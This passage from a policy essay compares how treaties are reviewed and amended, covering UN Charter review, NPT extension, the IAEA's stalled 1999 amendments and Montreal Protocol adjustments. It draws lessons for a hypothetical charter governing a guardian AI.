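Ryan accepts that the prospects for amending the Charter are bleak but argues that a conference would still be useful. It would give the more than 140 current members that did not found the UN a formal voice in reviewing the Charter. The permanent members would have to respond publicly to the changes other states wanted.

Governments could also make political commitments that need no ratification. Ryan gives the example of Article 27(3), which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on certain measures for settling it peacefully. The Council has rarely applied this rule, and a conference could reaffirm it. Governments could also build on a 2022 Assembly decision that requires a debate within ten working days of any veto.

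These examples show that states can respond to the veto without amending the Charter, but not that they need a conference to do so. The Assembly adopted the 2022 rule in its ordinary work and could adopt a declaration on Article 27(3) in the same way. A conference might attract more attention and bring in more senior politicians, which could make obstruction more embarrassing. But sceptics expect it to raise hopes it could not meet and leave the UN weaker.

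### The fear of reopening the Charter

Some governments worry that a conference would weaken commitments they value, especially on human rights and gender equality. The Soviet bloc gave a similar warning in 1959, although it wanted to protect the existing balance of power. Bellion-Jourdan also finds that some states expect a result worse than the present Charter.

Aly's answer relies on the coalition's analysis of General Assembly votes, which found that attempts to roll back norms on climate change, gender and human rights had failed to win two-thirds majorities. An amendment would need such a majority at the conference and then the required ratifications. The veto that blocks reform would also help block a harmful amendment if at least one permanent member opposed it.

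The thresholds offer much less protection against declarations. Ryan concedes that they would not by themselves prevent a non-binding text from diluting existing commitments. This is awkward for his argument, because non-binding texts are also the main practical benefit he expects from a conference without amendments. The same kind of declaration that could strengthen Article 27(3) in practice could also weaken a human rights commitment. To address this, Ryan proposes that the Assembly define the conference's scope in advance and that the conference begin by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles. That would reduce the risk, but a narrow agenda would disappoint states that wanted to examine the whole Charter.

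### Reviews under three other treaties

The IAEA Statute has a clause much like Article 109(3). Article XVIII.B put the question of a general review on the agenda of the 1961 General Conference, the fifth annual session after the Statute entered into force. If a majority of members present and voting approved, the review would take place at the next annual conference. Members can propose a general review at later sessions under the same procedure. The threshold is much lower than the UN's, and no smaller council has to agree. Even so, the clause has not led to an overhaul of the Statute. Every amendment now in force changed only Article VI, which deals with the Board of Governors.

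The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, had by contrast an initial term of 25 years. Article X required the parties to hold a conference at the end of that term and decide, by a majority of all parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not specify what would happen if they failed to decide. Lawyers could argue that the treaty would continue, but no government could be sure that the others would agree.

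The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and many other countries wanted an indefinite extension. Some non-aligned states preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would give them another chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. Once it was clear that a majority supported indefinite extension, the conference adopted it on 11 May without a vote. In return, the parties agreed on a stronger review process, disarmament principles that included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East.

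The conference also had to review how the treaty was working, but the parties failed to agree on a final declaration. They settled only the question that had a deadline.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, required the UN Secretary-General to convene a review conference seven years after it entered into force in 2002. The drafters had listed aggression among the crimes within the court's jurisdiction but had not agreed on a definition, and the court could not try anyone for the crime until states adopted one. A working group spent several years preparing a text.

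The parties met in Kampala, Uganda, from 31 May to 11 June 2010 and adopted a definition by consensus. To reach agreement, they delayed its effect. The court could use the new jurisdiction only after 30 ratifications and another decision by the parties, no earlier than 2017. The jurisdiction began in July 2018. At Kampala the parties also reviewed Article 124, as required, and decided to keep it. This temporary provision let a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years.

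### Does a review need a deadline with consequences?

One explanation for these different results is that a review takes place when inaction has a consequence, and lapses when it has none.

| Review | What the treaty required | If states decided nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 109(3) | A vote in 1955 on whether to hold a conference | Charter continued unchanged | Decision in principle, but no conference |
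| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII.B | An agenda item in 1961; a review only if a majority approved | Statute continued unchanged | No overhaul |
| NPT, Article X | A conference after 25 years to decide the treaty's duration | Treaty's future in doubt | Indefinite extension in 1995 |
| NPT, regular reviews | A conference after five years, then at five-year intervals if a majority asked | Treaty continued unchanged | Ten conferences from 1975 to 2022; four agreed on a substantive final document |
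| Rome Statute, Article 123 | A conference convened by the UN Secretary-General | Court still unable to try aggression | Definition adopted in 2010 |

The UN, the IAEA and the 1995 extension fit this explanation. The NPT's regular reviews don't fit, because parties have met about every five years since 1975 although the treaty would have continued without those meetings. Kampala fits only partly. Failure there would have left the court without one of its intended powers, but governments that disliked that power could easily have accepted that outcome.

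A better explanation treats holding a review and deciding something at it separately. States usually hold a review when the treaty names a date and someone to convene it, or when regular meetings have become routine. The UN and IAEA clauses were weaker because they required only a vote on whether to hold a review. Whether states reach a decision at a review depends more on whether failing to decide would have consequences. The regular NPT conferences often ended without agreement, whereas the 1995 conference took the one decision it could not safely postpone. Similarly, the three-yearly reviews in some AI treaty drafts may ensure that governments meet, but not that they correct anything.

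The great powers' interests are a rival explanation. The nuclear powers wanted the NPT to continue in 1995, but the permanent members had little to gain from a conference about their own veto. Kampala is some evidence against this explanation, since the permanent members disliked giving the court power over aggression without the Security Council's approval. However, the compromise exempted the nationals of states outside the Rome Statute, including China, Russia and the United States. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations completely, and the contrast within the 1995 conference is the best evidence that a deadline has an effect of its own.

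Deadlines are also dangerous, because they give leverage to anyone who would prefer the treaty to expire. The NPT limited this danger by letting a majority decide. If a guardian AI's mandate expired after 25 years and renewal needed the consent of every leading AI power, any one of them could end the guardian's protection by refusing.

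## The IAEA Statute and acceptance by two-thirds of a growing membership

No member of the IAEA has a veto over amendments to its Statute. Members have changed the text three times since 1957. But two more amendments, which the General Conference approved without a vote on 1 October 1999, had still not come into force by late 2026. No great power blocked them, but most governments have never sent in their acceptance.

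### How Article XVIII works

Any member may propose an amendment. The Director General must send the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. The Conference must consider the Board of Governors' comments on the proposal before it votes, but the Board cannot reject the text.

After the Conference approves an amendment by a two-thirds vote, each government that accepts it deposits an instrument of acceptance with the United States, which keeps the Statute's records as depositary. Once two-thirds of all members have done so, the amendment binds every member that stays in the Agency.

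At the present membership, 61 governments can keep an amendment out of force by not accepting it. They do not have to object to it or agree with one another.

### The three amendments in force

All three changed the make-up of the Board of Governors.

| Approved | In force | Time taken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1961 | 31 January 1963 | 16 months | Elected seats on the Board raised to 12 |
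| 28 September 1970 | 1 June 1973 | 32 months | Elected seats raised from 12 to 22 |
| 27 September 1984 | 28 December 1989 | 63 months | Seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology raised from nine to ten |

The first amendment was accepted quickly. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.3 of the Statute* (1962) reported 38 acceptances within a year, of the 52 required from a membership of 77. The United States had accepted in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July. Ethiopia became the 52nd state to accept on 31 December. New members had joined by then, which had probably raised the requirement, and the amendment took effect a month later, when Spain became the 53rd. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1963) lists the dates.

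Members prepared the second amendment with unusual care, but accepting it took twice as long as accepting the first. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1970) recounts that the Conference twice asked the Board to review Article VI. A committee open to every member met eleven times on the subject, and the Board met nine times.

The third amendment replaced the word "nine" with "ten" in two places. The Board recommended it unanimously in June 1984, and its 21 sponsors included the United States, the Soviet Union, India and China, which had joined the Agency that year. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984) is barely a page long. Yet the change came into force only at the end of 1989, according to the copy of the Statute hosted by UN-Oceans, a UN coordinating body. Controversy cannot explain why a one-word change sponsored by both superpowers took more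 than five years.

The UN Charter's amendments took between 20 and 30 months each, so the absence of a veto did not make the IAEA noticeably faster.

### The 1999 amendment to the Board

The first of the two amendments from 1999 would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten. The amendment would instead give each area a fixed number of designated seats, 18 in all, and raise the number of elected seats from 22 to 25. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) distributes the seats as follows.

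| Area | Elected seats now | Elected seats under the amendment | Designated seats under the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Far East | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| North America | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared between areas | 2 | 3 | 0 |
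| Total | 22 | 25 | 18 |

Japan had proposed the amendment, Slovenia had modified it, and the final numbers were a compromise. According to Iran's delegate, the European Union had originally wanted only six more seats. Ecuador, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean states, said the distribution fell short of their expectations. To soften the result, the Conference agreed that Latin America and Eastern Europe would take turns in one of the shared seats, starting with Latin America. Chile joined the consensus but complained that the Conference's president had taken up a proposal the Latin American group had already rejected in the Board. The IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999) reports these exchanges.

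The amendment's new paragraph K adds a second condition. Even after two-thirds of members accept the amendment, the Board cannot expand until it adopts a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas and the General Conference confirms that list. Each body must approve the list by 90 per cent of those present and voting. Japan's earlier proposal had also required a list, but with majorities of only two-thirds, according to an IAEA background paper.

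The difficulty is which regional group to put Israel in. Iraq's delegate said that placing it in the Middle East and South Asia group would cause problems because of its nuclear arsenal and its refusal to join the NPT. Iraq, Syria and Iran all supported a larger Board but refused to endorse paragraph K. Iran warned that a dispute over the list could block the whole expansion. Syria proposed splitting the paragraph's first sentence in two so that the new seats would no longer depend on the list. The Conference adopted the text unchanged.

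If all 181 members voted on the list, 163 would have to approve it and 19 could block it. The Agency's 21 Arab members could therefore defeat a list that put Israel in their area if nearly all of them voted against it. In the Board, four votes out of 35 would be enough to block the list. The Conference has lately struggled to agree even on routine resolutions. Russia's mission in Vienna said that the September 2026 session had failed to adopt any of its five customary resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). An Agency leaflet encouraging governments to accept the amendment describes acceptance by two-thirds as only "a first step" (IAEA).

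### The companion amendment on budgets

On the same day in 1999, the Conference approved an amendment to Article XIV.A that would let the Agency budget for two years at a time. The amendment has no equivalent of paragraph K and takes nothing away from any member. Every year from 2005 to 2024, the Conference urged members to accept it. In a 2023 decision published by the IAEA, the Conference called two-year budgets the "virtually universal practice" of UN organisations. The IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) added that preparing a budget every year takes considerable staff time when the Agency is short of money.

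The appeals have had little effect. In 2016 the budget amendment had 57 of the 112 acceptances it needed, according to the IAEA. By June 2025 it had 62 of the 120 it then needed, so the shortfall had grown from 55 to 58. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*, still listed 62 in June 2026.

### The moving target

The Board amendment has done slightly better, but the number of acceptances it needs keeps rising too. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2019) counted 62 of the 114 acceptances needed. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2021) reported no new acceptances, and the requirement had risen to 116. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 of the 120 needed. Niger accepted in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, according to Treaty Database's *Amendment to article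 VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The Director General has reported on this amendment every second year since 2007, so the next count is probably due in 2027.

| Date | Members | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 171 | 114 | 62 | 52 |
| June 2021 | 173 | 116 | 62 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 180 | 120 | 68 | 52 |
| April 2026 | 181 | 121 | 70 | 51 |

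If the Agency has M members and A of them have accepted the amendment, the number of acceptances still needed is two-thirds of M, rounded up, minus A. Every three new members raise the requirement by two, so the number still needed falls only if more than two members accept for every three that join. Between 2019 and 2025 nine states joined the Agency, which raised the requirement by six, and six states accepted the amendment, so the number still needed did not change.

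New members are a large part of the reason the Board amendment has not been accepted by two-thirds of the membership. A state that joins the Agency accepts the Statute as it stands, so it has to accept a pending amendment separately. About 128 of today's members had joined by the end of 1999, and 67 of them have accepted the amendment. Of the 53 that joined later, only Honduras, San Marino and Turkmenistan have accepted it.

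The number of acceptances required cannot rise forever, because few states remain outside the Agency. If membership stopped at 195, the amendment would need 130 acceptances, 60 more than it has. Eight states have accepted it since July 2019. At that pace, another 60 would take about 50 years, and the Conference would still have to agree on the list of areas.

### Why so few governments have accepted

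The members that have not accepted include Russia, China, India, Indonesia, Egypt, Iran, Australia and the United States, which collects the other governments' instruments of acceptance.

Concern about losing influence may not fully explain why some of these governments have held back. A larger Board would reduce the weight of each vote from one in 35 to one in 43, which a state with a secure seat might dislike. But France and Britain had the same reason to hold back, and both accepted in 2001. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the budget amendment either, although it would not reduce their influence.

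Comparing the two lists of acceptances helps show how much deliberate opposition there is. Of the 56 states that have accepted both amendments, 51 deposited the two instruments on the same day, so a government that takes up the matter usually deals with both at once. Only six states have accepted the budget amendment but not the Board amendment: Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria. Iran and Syria had objected to paragraph K in 1999, so their omission was probably deliberate. But 105 of the 181 members have accepted neither amendment, and opposition to paragraph K cannot explain why they have not accepted the budget amendment.

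Paragraph K may still discourage some governments, because there is little point in asking a parliament to approve a Board that a dispute over Israel could prevent from ever meeting. But it does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the budget amendment, which it does not affect, has eight fewer acceptances than the Board amendment. The comparison is imperfect, since the budget amendment offers no one a seat and so gives governments less reason to hurry.

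Slow parliaments explain part of the delay, but under the same rule in 1962, more than 50 governments finished their procedures within 16 months. The 1999 amendment received 35 acceptances in its first five years. Acceptances then nearly stopped, with none between September 2014 and May 2018.

No member has much incentive to accept the amendment. A government gains nothing by accepting until 120 others have done the same, and it will get the larger Board anyway if enough others accept. The existing Board works in the meantime. The 1999 resolution urged members to accept "as soon as possible" but set no target date, whereas the UN General Assembly had set one in 1963.

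Persuasion has helped a little. The Director General raises the amendment in meetings with governments, and member states organised an event to promote it during the 2024 General Conference. Eight states have accepted it since the start of 2022, compared with two in the preceding seven years, but the increase is far too small to close the gap.

### Ways to prevent a stall

One remedy is to fix the number of acceptances required on the day members approve an amendment. The IAEA Statute itself needed a fixed 18 ratifications to take effect, however many states signed it. If the threshold were two-thirds of the 1999 membership, the Board amendment would need about 86 acceptances. It has 70, so it would still be about 16 short after 27 years. Membership growth therefore accounts for about 35 of the 51 missing acceptances, and inaction by the older members for the rest.

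In 1995, parties to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, agreed to ban exports of such waste from richer to poorer countries. As more states joined, the parties disagreed about how many ratifications the ban needed. In 2011 they settled on three-quarters of the states that had been parties in 1995. Freezing the count made it possible for the ban to come into force, but that took another eight years, until December 2019.

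A frozen count of required acceptances becomes less fair the longer an amendment waits. In the IAEA today, 86 acceptances would come from fewer than half of the members but would change the Statute for all 181. A frozen count therefore works best with a time limit, so that an old majority cannot bind a membership that has since changed.

Time limits come in two forms, and the first sets a deadline for each state. A 1947 draft charter for an International Trade Organization, held by the National Library of New Zealand, let the organisation's conference set a period for accepting certain amendments. Members that missed it would have had to withdraw unless two-thirds of those voting waived the requirement. The organisation never came into existence, so nobody knows how the rule would have worked. The threat is also hard to believe when the amendment is minor, since the IAEA would not expel the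 United States, Russia and China over the size of its Board.

The other form sets a deadline, and the amendment lapses if too few states accept it in time. A lapse makes it clear that the amendment has failed and lets supporters try a different text, though a deadline does not make governments act. Ten years after its approval, the Board amendment had 49 acceptances. If it had lapsed then, members could have negotiated a new version without paragraph K. However, a few more months of delay might defeat an amendment that was close to success, and opponents would know that.

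A simpler rule would require new members to accept all pending amendments when they join. They already accept the whole Statute then, so one more clause would add little work. If the IAEA had done this since 1999, the Board amendment would now have 120 acceptances, one short of the 121 it needs.

Drafters could also exempt minor changes from ratification. Article 100 of the trade organisation's final charter of 1948, also held by the National Library of New Zealand, let two-thirds of all members approve, with immediate effect, any amendment that did not alter members' obligations. Under such a rule, the IAEA could have had two-year budgets a quarter of a century ago. The rule is riskier for changes to a governing board, which may decide who controls the organisation without altering any member's obligations. Drafters of a guardian AI charter would have to exclude the global AI authority's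 membership and voting rules from any such exemption, because a bloc could otherwise add allies to the governing council and take control without amending anything else.

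## The Montreal Protocol and adjustments that bind without ratification

The IAEA's amendment to allow two-year budgets has not taken effect after 27 years because too few governments have accepted it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol made a much larger change in about eight months. In London in June 1990 they replaced a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out, and by March 1991 the new limits bound every party. No government had to ratify them, because the parties used the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9).

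### Article 2(9) step by step

The parties must base any adjustment on an expert assessment. Article 6 requires them to assess the Protocol's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. One of these is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). It and its committees rely on more than 150 volunteers who study how people make and use each chemical and what could replace it.

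The panels inform the parties but cannot change a limit. For example, one TEAP committee studies methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the committee reported that emissions from treating goods in quarantine and before shipment continue unabated, although effective and safer alternatives exist. The parties have left those uses outside the phase-out.

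The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The *Montreal Protocol* allows a vote only "as a last resort", after every effort at consensus has failed.

Once the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies every government. The adjustment normally becomes law six months after the date of that notice. A party that spoke or voted against the adjustment has no right to opt out.

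The depositary is supposed to send the notice at once, but the notice has to include the text in six languages. After the parties adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995, the depositary took two months to send the notice, so most of the new limits became law on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). A typical adjustment takes about 14 months from proposal to binding law, including the six months' warning before the meeting.

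### Who can block an adjustment

The original Protocol gave extra weight to the countries that used the most controlled substances. An adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of these substances. A few industrialised countries used most of the world's CFCs at the time, so together they could block any adjustment.

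Relaxing the treaty's main commitment was even harder. Under the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol*, the halving of CFC use would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided to stop it.

If votes had been weighted by consumption, industrialised countries' voting weight would have fallen towards zero as they stopped using CFCs. Control over adjustments would have passed to the countries with later deadlines, and within each group the countries slowest to give up the chemicals would have had the most weight.

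The London Amendment (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990) replaced this rule with today's double majority, which requires separate majorities of developing countries and other countries. The Protocol calls the developing countries "Article 5 parties", after the article that gives them extra time. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year.

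The double majority mainly protects the industrialised countries today. Suppose that 148 developing countries and 50 others all voted. The developing countries alone could supply the 132 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but they would also need a majority of the other 50, which is 26. The European Union's 27 members could therefore block an adjustment that everyone else supported. The developing countries hardly need a separate majority, because 67 of them could block a two-thirds majority anyway. Their separate majority mattered more in 1990, when they made up a smaller share of the parties.

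The London Amendment changed the voting rule for adjustments, but it bound only the states that accepted it, and some did not do so until after 2000. For years, some parties were formally under the double majority and others under the old consumption rule. An adjustment that satisfied one rule but not the other would have caused a serious dispute.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never voted. In July 2026, when they were struggling to fill a committee, the head of the secretariat hoped to avoid what would have been the first vote under the Protocol, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The parties then approved the members by acclamation. The double majority has therefore mattered only by letting negotiators estimate who would win if consensus failed.

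### New substances need an amendment

Article 2(10) requires any proposal to control a new chemical to follow the amendment procedure of the parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention. The 1987 text added that a decision on new substances would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it, which was hard to reconcile with a procedure that requires ratification. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

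By default, the parent treaty requires two-thirds of the parties to ratify an amendment before it takes effect, but the parties can set a different number. Each of the five amendments so far has required only 20 ratifications. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and others can join when they are ready. The IAEA could not safely use such a low threshold, because 20 members could then change the Statute for all 181.

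A state is free to refuse an amendment, but it may then lose access to a chemical it still needs. The London Amendment requires its parties to ban imports of the newly controlled substances from any state that has not accepted the controls on them, unless a meeting of the parties finds that the state complies with the controls anyway. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers the refrigerants known as hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contains a similar ban on trade with states that have not joined it, starting in 2033.

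After an amendment has brought a substance under control, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. The rule is that an adjustment binds "all Parties", but it does not affect a state that has not accepted the amendment, because that state has no limits on the substance to tighten. If the parties adjusted the HFC limits now, the change would bind the 176 parties to the Kigali Amendment but not Iran or Ukraine, which have yet to ratify it.

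An AI charter could divide changes in the same way. Parties could change a computing-power threshold by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to ban a new category of system. This would require a clear boundary between the two kinds of change. Chemists can tell whether a compound is on a list, but it may be much harder to tell whether a new kind of AI system falls under an existing limit.

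### Adjustments and amendments from the same meetings

At four meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the two procedures can be compared under nearly the same conditions.

| Meeting | Adopted | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) |
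| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) |

The London adjustments phased out the five original CFCs and the halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. The London amendment added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform, and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The parties wanted the amendment in force by 1 January 1992, but too few had ratified it by then. The United States and Britain ratified it only in the second half of December 1991, according to the Dutch government's Verdragenbank. Judging by the date the amendment took effect, the 20th ratification came in May 1992.

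The Copenhagen adjustments brought forward the deadlines for substances already covered. The amendment added controls on methyl bromide and two groups of chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as less damaging replacements for CFCs. The amendment came into force nine months after the adjustments, the smallest gap of the four.

Adjustments and amendments differ more in coverage than in speed. The London adjustments applied to every party from the day they took effect. The United Arab Emirates accepted the London Amendment only in 2005, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* dates universal ratification of the first four amendments to 2014, 24 years after the London Amendment was adopted.

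The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and an all-night final session. It entered into force on 1 January 2019. The parties had chosen that date in advance, and 20 of them had ratified more than a year before it, so ratification did not cause the delay, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Persuading the rest to join has taken longer. In November 2026, ten years after adoption, 176 of the 198 parties had joined, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Algeria, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Qatar were among the 22 that had not.

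The Kigali Amendment has been much more successful than the IAEA's 1999 Board amendment. Twenty ratifications were enough to bring it into force, while the Board amendment has 70 acceptances and still has not taken effect.

### Seven rounds of adjustment

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings.

| Year and place | Main changes |
|---|---|
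| 1990, London | Industrialised countries to end use of the original CFCs and halons by 2000, instead of halving CFCs and freezing halons |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Their deadline for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform moved to 1996, and for halons to 1994 |
| 1995, Vienna | Their methyl bromide use to end by 2010; their HCFC allowance cut; first limits on both for developing countries |
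| 1997, Montreal | Methyl bromide deadline moved to 2005 for industrialised countries and set at 2015 for developing ones |
| 1999, Beijing | Cuts to the extra amounts that industrialised countries could produce for developing countries |
| 2007, Montreal | Developing countries' HCFC deadline moved from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment |
| 2018, Quito | New exemptions for some HCFC uses in industrialised countries |

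Some of these changes altered only a few words. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cuts the HCFC allowance by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". That change was binding within eight months. Replacing "nine" with "ten" in the IAEA Statute was no more controversial but took more than five years.

Scheduled reviews worked well with the power to make binding adjustments. The London Amendment set 2005 as the end date for methyl chloroform and required the parties to review in 1992 whether they could move faster. They did so in Copenhagen and brought the date forward to 1996. The governments reviewing the limit could change it at the same meeting, whereas a UN Charter review conference could only recommend amendments, which then needed ratification.

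The Quito round loosened the controls. Industrialised countries were due to stop using HCFCs in 2020, apart from a small allowance for servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The parties added more permitted uses, such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, and gave themselves the power to approve essential uses. They adopted these adjustments on 9 November 2018, and the changes took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023). The exemptions were modest and did not threaten the phase-out, but they show that the parties can loosen limits as quickly as they can tighten them, and Article 2(9) requires the same majority for both.

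The Kigali Amendment widened what the parties can adjust but kept the same voting rule and six-month periods. The Protocol measures most limits by multiplying each chemical's weight by its ozone-depleting potential, which is its damage to the ozone layer compared with a standard CFC's. The parties could always adjust these potentials. HFCs barely affect the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so their limits use global warming potentials instead. The UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) includes the new clause that lets the parties adjust those too.

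The parties do not seem to have considered a formal proposal for an adjustment in 2025 or 2026. They came closest in July 2025, when they discussed the servicing allowance from the 2007 round, which lets developing countries that have phased out HCFCs keep using an average of 2.5 per cent of their baseline each year from 2030 to 2040. They agreed to leave the allowance unchanged and saw no need for a formal decision. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they adopted 22 decisions, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the main ones includes no adjustment.

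Pressure for another round may come from the HFC limits. In *10 Years After Kigali*, Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, urged governments to start thinking about a faster transition away from HFCs. In July 2026, Lesotho asked for more study of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control, but it withdrew the request. The parties could tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, but controlling nitrous oxide would need an amendment.

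### Binding states without fresh consent

The early adjustments greatly changed countries' obligations, though the word "adjustment" suggests a technical correction. A parliament that approved the Protocol in 1988 had agreed to halve the country's use of five CFCs. Less than five years later, adjustments had committed the country to giving them up entirely by 1996, without another parliamentary vote. A government that wanted to close an industry could also have agreed to do so at an international meeting and then told its parliament the matter was settled.

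Defenders of the procedure reply that states consented in advance. Article 2(9) was in the text they ratified, and it covers only chemicals whose control they had already accepted. The parties have also adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no government has had to obey a limit after losing a vote on it. But some governments may have joined the consensus only because they expected to lose a vote.

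Under the London Amendment, a party can also withdraw by giving notice at any time after four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limits. The withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but an adjustment usually takes effect in less than a year. If a state had given notice on the day the 1995 adjustments were adopted, most of those adjustments would still have bound it for about four months. This overlap matters little in practice, because the parties normally set new limits to begin years later. The trade restrictions on non-parties are a stronger reason to stay.

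The London Amendment gave developing countries additional protection. It acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on money and technology from the industrialised countries. If this help is inadequate, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations, although the adjustment still binds it. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime.

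This bargain depends on continued funding. In 2026 TEAP initially estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. The parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. Several donors had argued that TEAP's scenarios were inflated and that earlier overestimates had left large sums unspent. If the donors are wrong, developing countries will have less reason to agree to further tightening of the limits.

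The parties can also penalize a state that does not comply. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had done so to any state. The Protocol has no police force, so its binding limits rely on this kind of pressure and on financial help.

### NRDC v. EPA and domestic law

An adjustment binds a state under international law, but the state's own courts may not enforce it. The best-known warning is the American case *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), although it concerned a different kind of decision.

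Industrialised countries had to end the production and import of methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties approved exemptions for the United States but set conditions, for example that users should draw on existing stocks before anyone produced more. NRDC sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that it had allowed more new production than those conditions permitted.

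A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency in August 2006, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce under the Clean Air Act, the statute that carries out the Protocol in the United States. It saw them as international commitments that governments would have to pursue through negotiation. It reasoned that if the parties' later decisions automatically became American law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

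The decisions in that case set conditions for using an exemption and did not go through Article 2(9). Adjustments have a firmer position in American law because the Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments adopted by the parties, and directs the EPA to speed up a phase-out when the parties do. The agency then writes the new limits into its regulations. A future court might extend the concern about delegating power to adjustments, but Congress has at least consented to them by statute.

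The ruling weakens the claim that adjustments need no domestic procedure. Adjustments avoid ratification each time because a legislature has already passed a law telling its officials to carry them out. A country without such a law may have to pass one after every adjustment, and would breach the Protocol if it missed the deadline.

For ordinary treaties, this dependence on domestic law gives legislatures and courts a late chance to resist. A guardian AI might enforce an adjusted limit directly, without waiting for national regulation. The global AI authority would then have more power over people's lives than the Meeting of the Parties has had, even if it used the same voting rule.

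### Few producers and available substitutes

Sceptics doubt that the procedure would have worked for a harder problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. The largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments that agreed to a faster phase-out were therefore asking their industries to change products, and few consumers had to give up refrigerators or air conditioning.

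The later history supports much of this argument. The parties moved fastest on chemicals that had ready replacements and made exceptions for uses that lacked them. Aircraft still depend on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, decades after industrialised countries stopped producing it for such uses. The protocol's adjustments have not led to a replacement. TEAP's experts expect recycled stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft designs now in production will need the chemical for at least another 50 years. The parties also granted the Quito exemptions because a few specialised uses had no alternatives.

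Yet substitutes exist partly because of the limits. In July 2026 TEAP's experts on insulating foam reported that regulation and shrinking supplies were driving manufacturers towards new chemicals, and that producers had expanded capacity to meet the demand. A credible deadline gives a company a reason to invest in an alternative. The aviation industry, by contrast, is reluctant to invest in one halon replacement because it does not know whether European rules made for other reasons will allow it.

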